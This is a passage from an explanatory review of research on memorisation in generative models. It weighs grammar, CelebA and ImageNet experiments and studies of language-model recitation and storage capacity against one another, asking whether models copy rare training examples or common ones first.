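A model can also copy part of a string. It might take the first eight letters from one training string and the last eight from another. Matches between halves are harder to interpret, because there are only 98,304 valid halves and the training strings contain many of them. Even a model that follows the grammar perfectly will therefore match some by chance. The researchers correct for this by estimating the share of copied pieces as

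λ = (matches − outputs × f) / (outputs × (1 − f)),

where f is the share of valid pieces that occur in the training data. Suppose a model produces 1,000 valid halves and f is 20%, so that chance alone should give 200 matches. If there are 360, λ is (360 − 200) / 800 = 0.2. A model that copied 200 halves and made up the other 800 would produce the same number, since 160 of the 800 would match by chance. The formula counts every excess match as copying, even if it has another cause.

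By this measure, the models began copying halves before they copied any detectable number of whole strings, and they copied halves built with common rules most. No training string occurred twice, but some of the halves did. By a rough count, each distinct half built with the most common rule occurred about 1.4 times on average in the training data, compared with 1.1 times for the rarest rule. Removing duplicate strings therefore doesn't remove duplicate parts, and these repeated parts may partly explain why the models copied common strings more.

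Around the time copying began, the models also used the most common rule too often and the rarer ones too seldom. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call this overproduction "slop", and found that it lasted longer in smaller models. They also found that models took longer to copy training sets with more rare strings, which makes sense if rare strings are harder to copy.

They repeated the experiment with 10,000 celebrity portraits from CelebA, which come with 40 labels such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick". They used these labels to estimate how common each portrait's combination of features was. The model again copied portraits with common combinations before those with rarer ones. By the end, 29% of its outputs were copies. The order was the same with 1,000 portraits, and copies eventually made up 98% of the output.

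### Looking for copies in sparse regions

If isolated training pictures are the ones at risk of being copied, copies should appear when a generator makes unusual pictures. Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, looked for such copies with a model trained on ImageNet. They steered it towards pictures that were unusual for their class, and used a second signal to keep the results realistic. They then compared 50,000 generated pictures with all 1.2 million training pictures, measuring distances in the internal coordinates of an image classifier.

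The generated pictures were on average 0.42 from their nearest training picture, compared with 0.29 for real photographs outside the training set. This is weak evidence against copying, because the researchers deliberately generated pictures from sparse regions, where even an original picture has distant neighbours. An average could also hide a small number of copies. The researchers also inspected the 500 closest pairs and found shared shapes and textures but no copies. This is stronger evidence, because any copies should have been among those pairs.

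However, ImageNet is a large training set, so the model may have been far from the stage at which copying begins. Steering it towards unusual pictures could also have pushed it away from the training examples. The result shows that a diffusion model can produce new pictures in sparse regions, but it doesn't show whether a model that starts copying will copy isolated pictures first.

### What makes language models recite

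*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that language models recite more of their training text when the model is larger, the text is repeated more often or the prompt is longer. All three relations are roughly log-linear, so each doubling of model size, repetition or prompt length adds about the same amount. The results were less consistent when comparing different model families. *Shared Path* (2025) found mostly the same effects of size and prompt length in multilingual models, although the largest MT5 model memorised less than a smaller one.

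A passage can be duplicated many times in the training text without being typical. Suppose a phrase occurs 1,000 times. If every occurrence is in a copy of the same novel, the next word is always the same, and a model that fits the data well will predict it with near certainty. If the phrase comes from 1,000 different texts that continue in 100 equally common ways, the model should give each continuation a probability of about 1%. Both cases have the same number of nearby examples, but the examples differ from one another only in the second. Similarly, the first Harry Potter book appears often in the training text but may have few different texts around it.

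The effect of prompt length has a similar explanation. Many texts contain the same three words, but very few share the same 100, so a longer prompt leaves fewer alternatives to the original continuation.

Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, tested whether a passage's complexity affects memorization after accounting for duplication. He turned each passage into a cloud of points, one for each token in its context, and estimated the cloud's intrinsic dimension. This measures variety within a passage, unlike the intrinsic dimension of a whole data set. An extract from a website's privacy policy had a dimension of about 2, and a description of places around an African lake had a dimension of about 9.

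| Copies in the training data | Effect of higher dimension on recitation |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Less recitation in models of every size |
| 10 to 99 | Slightly less in large models, slightly more in small ones |
| 100 to 999 | Almost none |

When exact duplicates were few, models reproduced simple passages most, which fits the grammar experiment. But Arnold counted only exact duplicates, and he notes that near-duplicates account for most of what language models memorise. Privacy policies often repeat one another with small changes, so the simple passages may have had many more near-duplicates than the complex ones. Duplication could therefore explain part of the result.

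### Recitation in ordinary use

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how often chatbots reproduce training text in ordinary use, when users aren't trying to extract it. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 everyday prompts, such as requests for a letter or a tutorial, and compared the answers with ten terabytes of text from the web. Depending on the model, about 7% to 15% of the output belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also appear online. The rates were similar in tens of thousands of real conversations, though those were with older models.

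People writing on the same subjects reused less. In each of the three kinds of writing compared, at least half of the human texts contained no such string. But some people copied on a large scale. Of 135 film reviews that overlapped heavily with web text, 122 were copies of other reviews.

Some overlap will happen by chance, because there are only so many ways to write a common sentence. To test whether training also contributed, Aerni and colleagues asked models to write news articles about events from before and after their training data ended. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events.

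Some of the reused strings occurred on only a few web pages, while others were stock phrases that anyone might write. Overall, the reused strings were somewhat more predictable than other strings of the same length from the same models. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite this study as one of several in which rare texts make up a surprisingly large share of what models memorise. For strings of about 50 characters, though, the evidence that models copy common phrases is at least as strong.

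Long matches are better evidence of memorisation, but only about 2.5% of the answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Many of the longest were code, including 1,024 characters from a tutorial on setting up a web server. Instructions to avoid existing text lowered the average overlap, from about 16% to 6% for the Llama models, but matches of 600 to 700 characters still occurred. The models were from 2024, so the rates may be different now.

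Unusual prompts have also made chatbots emit long passages of their training text. Models may copy when an input is far from their data, as Ivgi and colleagues suggested, or such prompts may weaken the effect of chat training. Aerni and colleagues note that models without chat training recite a lot of training data, especially repeated passages. Chat training seems to block most simple attempts to extract it.

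A prompt unlike anything in the chat training data may make a model behave as it did before chat training. The prompt is unusual, but the passage the model recites in response could have appeared many times in the original training text. If the model recited the same passages after ordinary prompts before chat training, the unusual prompt can't be the reason it memorised them. Recitation of this kind is therefore weak evidence that models memorise rare text most.

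### How much a model can store

A model with limited storage can't memorise everything, so it matters how much space each example takes. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation in bits, using the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, storing the text with that model's help takes about 200 bits. Suppose a passage takes 200 bits to store with a reference model that has learned only general patterns, and 150 bits with the trained model. The trained model has then memorised 50 bits of the passage.

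To measure how much a model can memorise in total, the researchers trained small models on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which amounts to 704 bits. As they added sequences, the total that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.9 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Storing each weight with twice as many bits raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

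Other measurements differ from 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this result with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits in another family of transformers that memorised random labels. Capacity evidently depends on the model, the training and the kind of material.

Even the highest estimate leaves very little room per token in a large training set. Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. If a 50-token passage needs 100 bits beyond what general patterns supply, the model could store about 290 million such passages, or 0.1% of the training text, and only if it stored nothing else.

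Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text after carefully removing duplicates. Models trained on small datasets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. When the dataset was large enough, they completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so the remaining successes came from general patterns. This result covers short passages and models much smaller than today's largest. It is consistent with a model reciting a whole Harry Potter book, because real training data contain many copies of famous texts.

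Limited storage should favour typical passages. If general patterns already predict most of a passage, the model may need only 20 more bits to reproduce it, so it can store five such passages in the space of one unusual passage that needs 100. But Morris and colleagues measure memorisation in bits, so the unusual passage counts five times as much as a typical one. A model could therefore reproduce mostly typical passages even if most of the bits it had memorised came from unusual ones.

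Limited storage capacity probably doesn't explain the order of copying in the grammar experiment. The most common strings take about 31 bits each and the rarest about 35, so all 20,000 need less than 700,000 bits. Even at 0.8 bits per weight, a network with 25 million weights could store nearly 30 times that much, although diffusion models may store less per weight than transformers.

### Can both findings be right?

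Researchers disagree partly because they define memorisation differently. Feldman and Zhang's score compares how well a network predicts an example's label when trained with and without that example. Typical examples score near zero because the network can usually predict their labels from the rest of the data, so the score nearly always picks out rare or mislabelled examples. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues counted what the model produced, even if other examples had helped it do so. An example made of familiar parts can therefore score low on the first measure and high on the second.

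The difference between whole examples and parts matters for the same reason. A common part occurs in many training examples, so the model learns it early and then has less to learn before it can reproduce a string made of such parts. A rare string contains at least one part that few other examples help the model learn. But this doesn't fully explain why isolated photographs are copied, because Merger and Goldt also counted copies of whole pictures.

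Another possible explanation is the order in which a model learns examples. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of the research, explains that networks learn shared structure faster because many examples push the weights in the same direction, while the details of a single example push them only occasionally. A model could therefore copy typical examples first and rare ones later, and would copy both if it trained for long enough. In the grammar experiment, copies eventually made up over 95% of the largest model's output, so few strings can have remained uncopied. However, Merger and Goldt also found more copying of isolated pictures in models that were still producing many new ones. The two results therefore differ in the middle stage of training as well as at the start and the end.

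The studies also measured rarity in different ways:

| Study | Measure of rarity | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Merger and Goldt | Distance between raw pictures | More copying of isolated pictures |
| Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, strings | Probability under the grammar | Common strings copied first |
| Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, portraits | Probability of the labelled features | Common portraits copied first |
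| Sehwag and colleagues | Density in a classifier's coordinates | No copies found among unusual pictures |
| Arnold | Variety within the passage | Simple passages recited more when duplicates were few |

A portrait can be common by one of these measures and rare by another. A smiling woman with brown hair has common features, but an unusual background could make the picture's raw pixels very different from those of all the others. Similarly, two strings can follow the same high-level rules but have few letters in common. Sehwag and colleagues found that even a diffusion model's own estimate of a picture's probability agreed poorly with other measures of density.

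Training changes these distances too. Feldman and Zhang found that memorised pictures ended up close to others of their class in a network's last layers. When they retrained only the final layer, using the pictures' coordinates in the trained network as input, the number of pictures with high memorisation scores fell from 18,099 to 38. So a picture that is isolated in pixels may not be isolated inside the network that has memorised it.

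The two experiments on portraits come closest to conflicting directly, because both used CelebA and the same distance test for copies. That test is more likely to flag copies of isolated pictures, which may have exaggerated Merger and Goldt's result. If portraits with common features also tend to have closer neighbours, the same bias would have worked against Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' result, making it more convincing. But they recorded when a model first copied each portrait, while Merger and Goldt recorded how much a model copied after a fixed amount of training. Applying both measures of rarity to the same models at several stages of training would show whether portraits with common features but no close neighbours are among the first or the last that the models copy.
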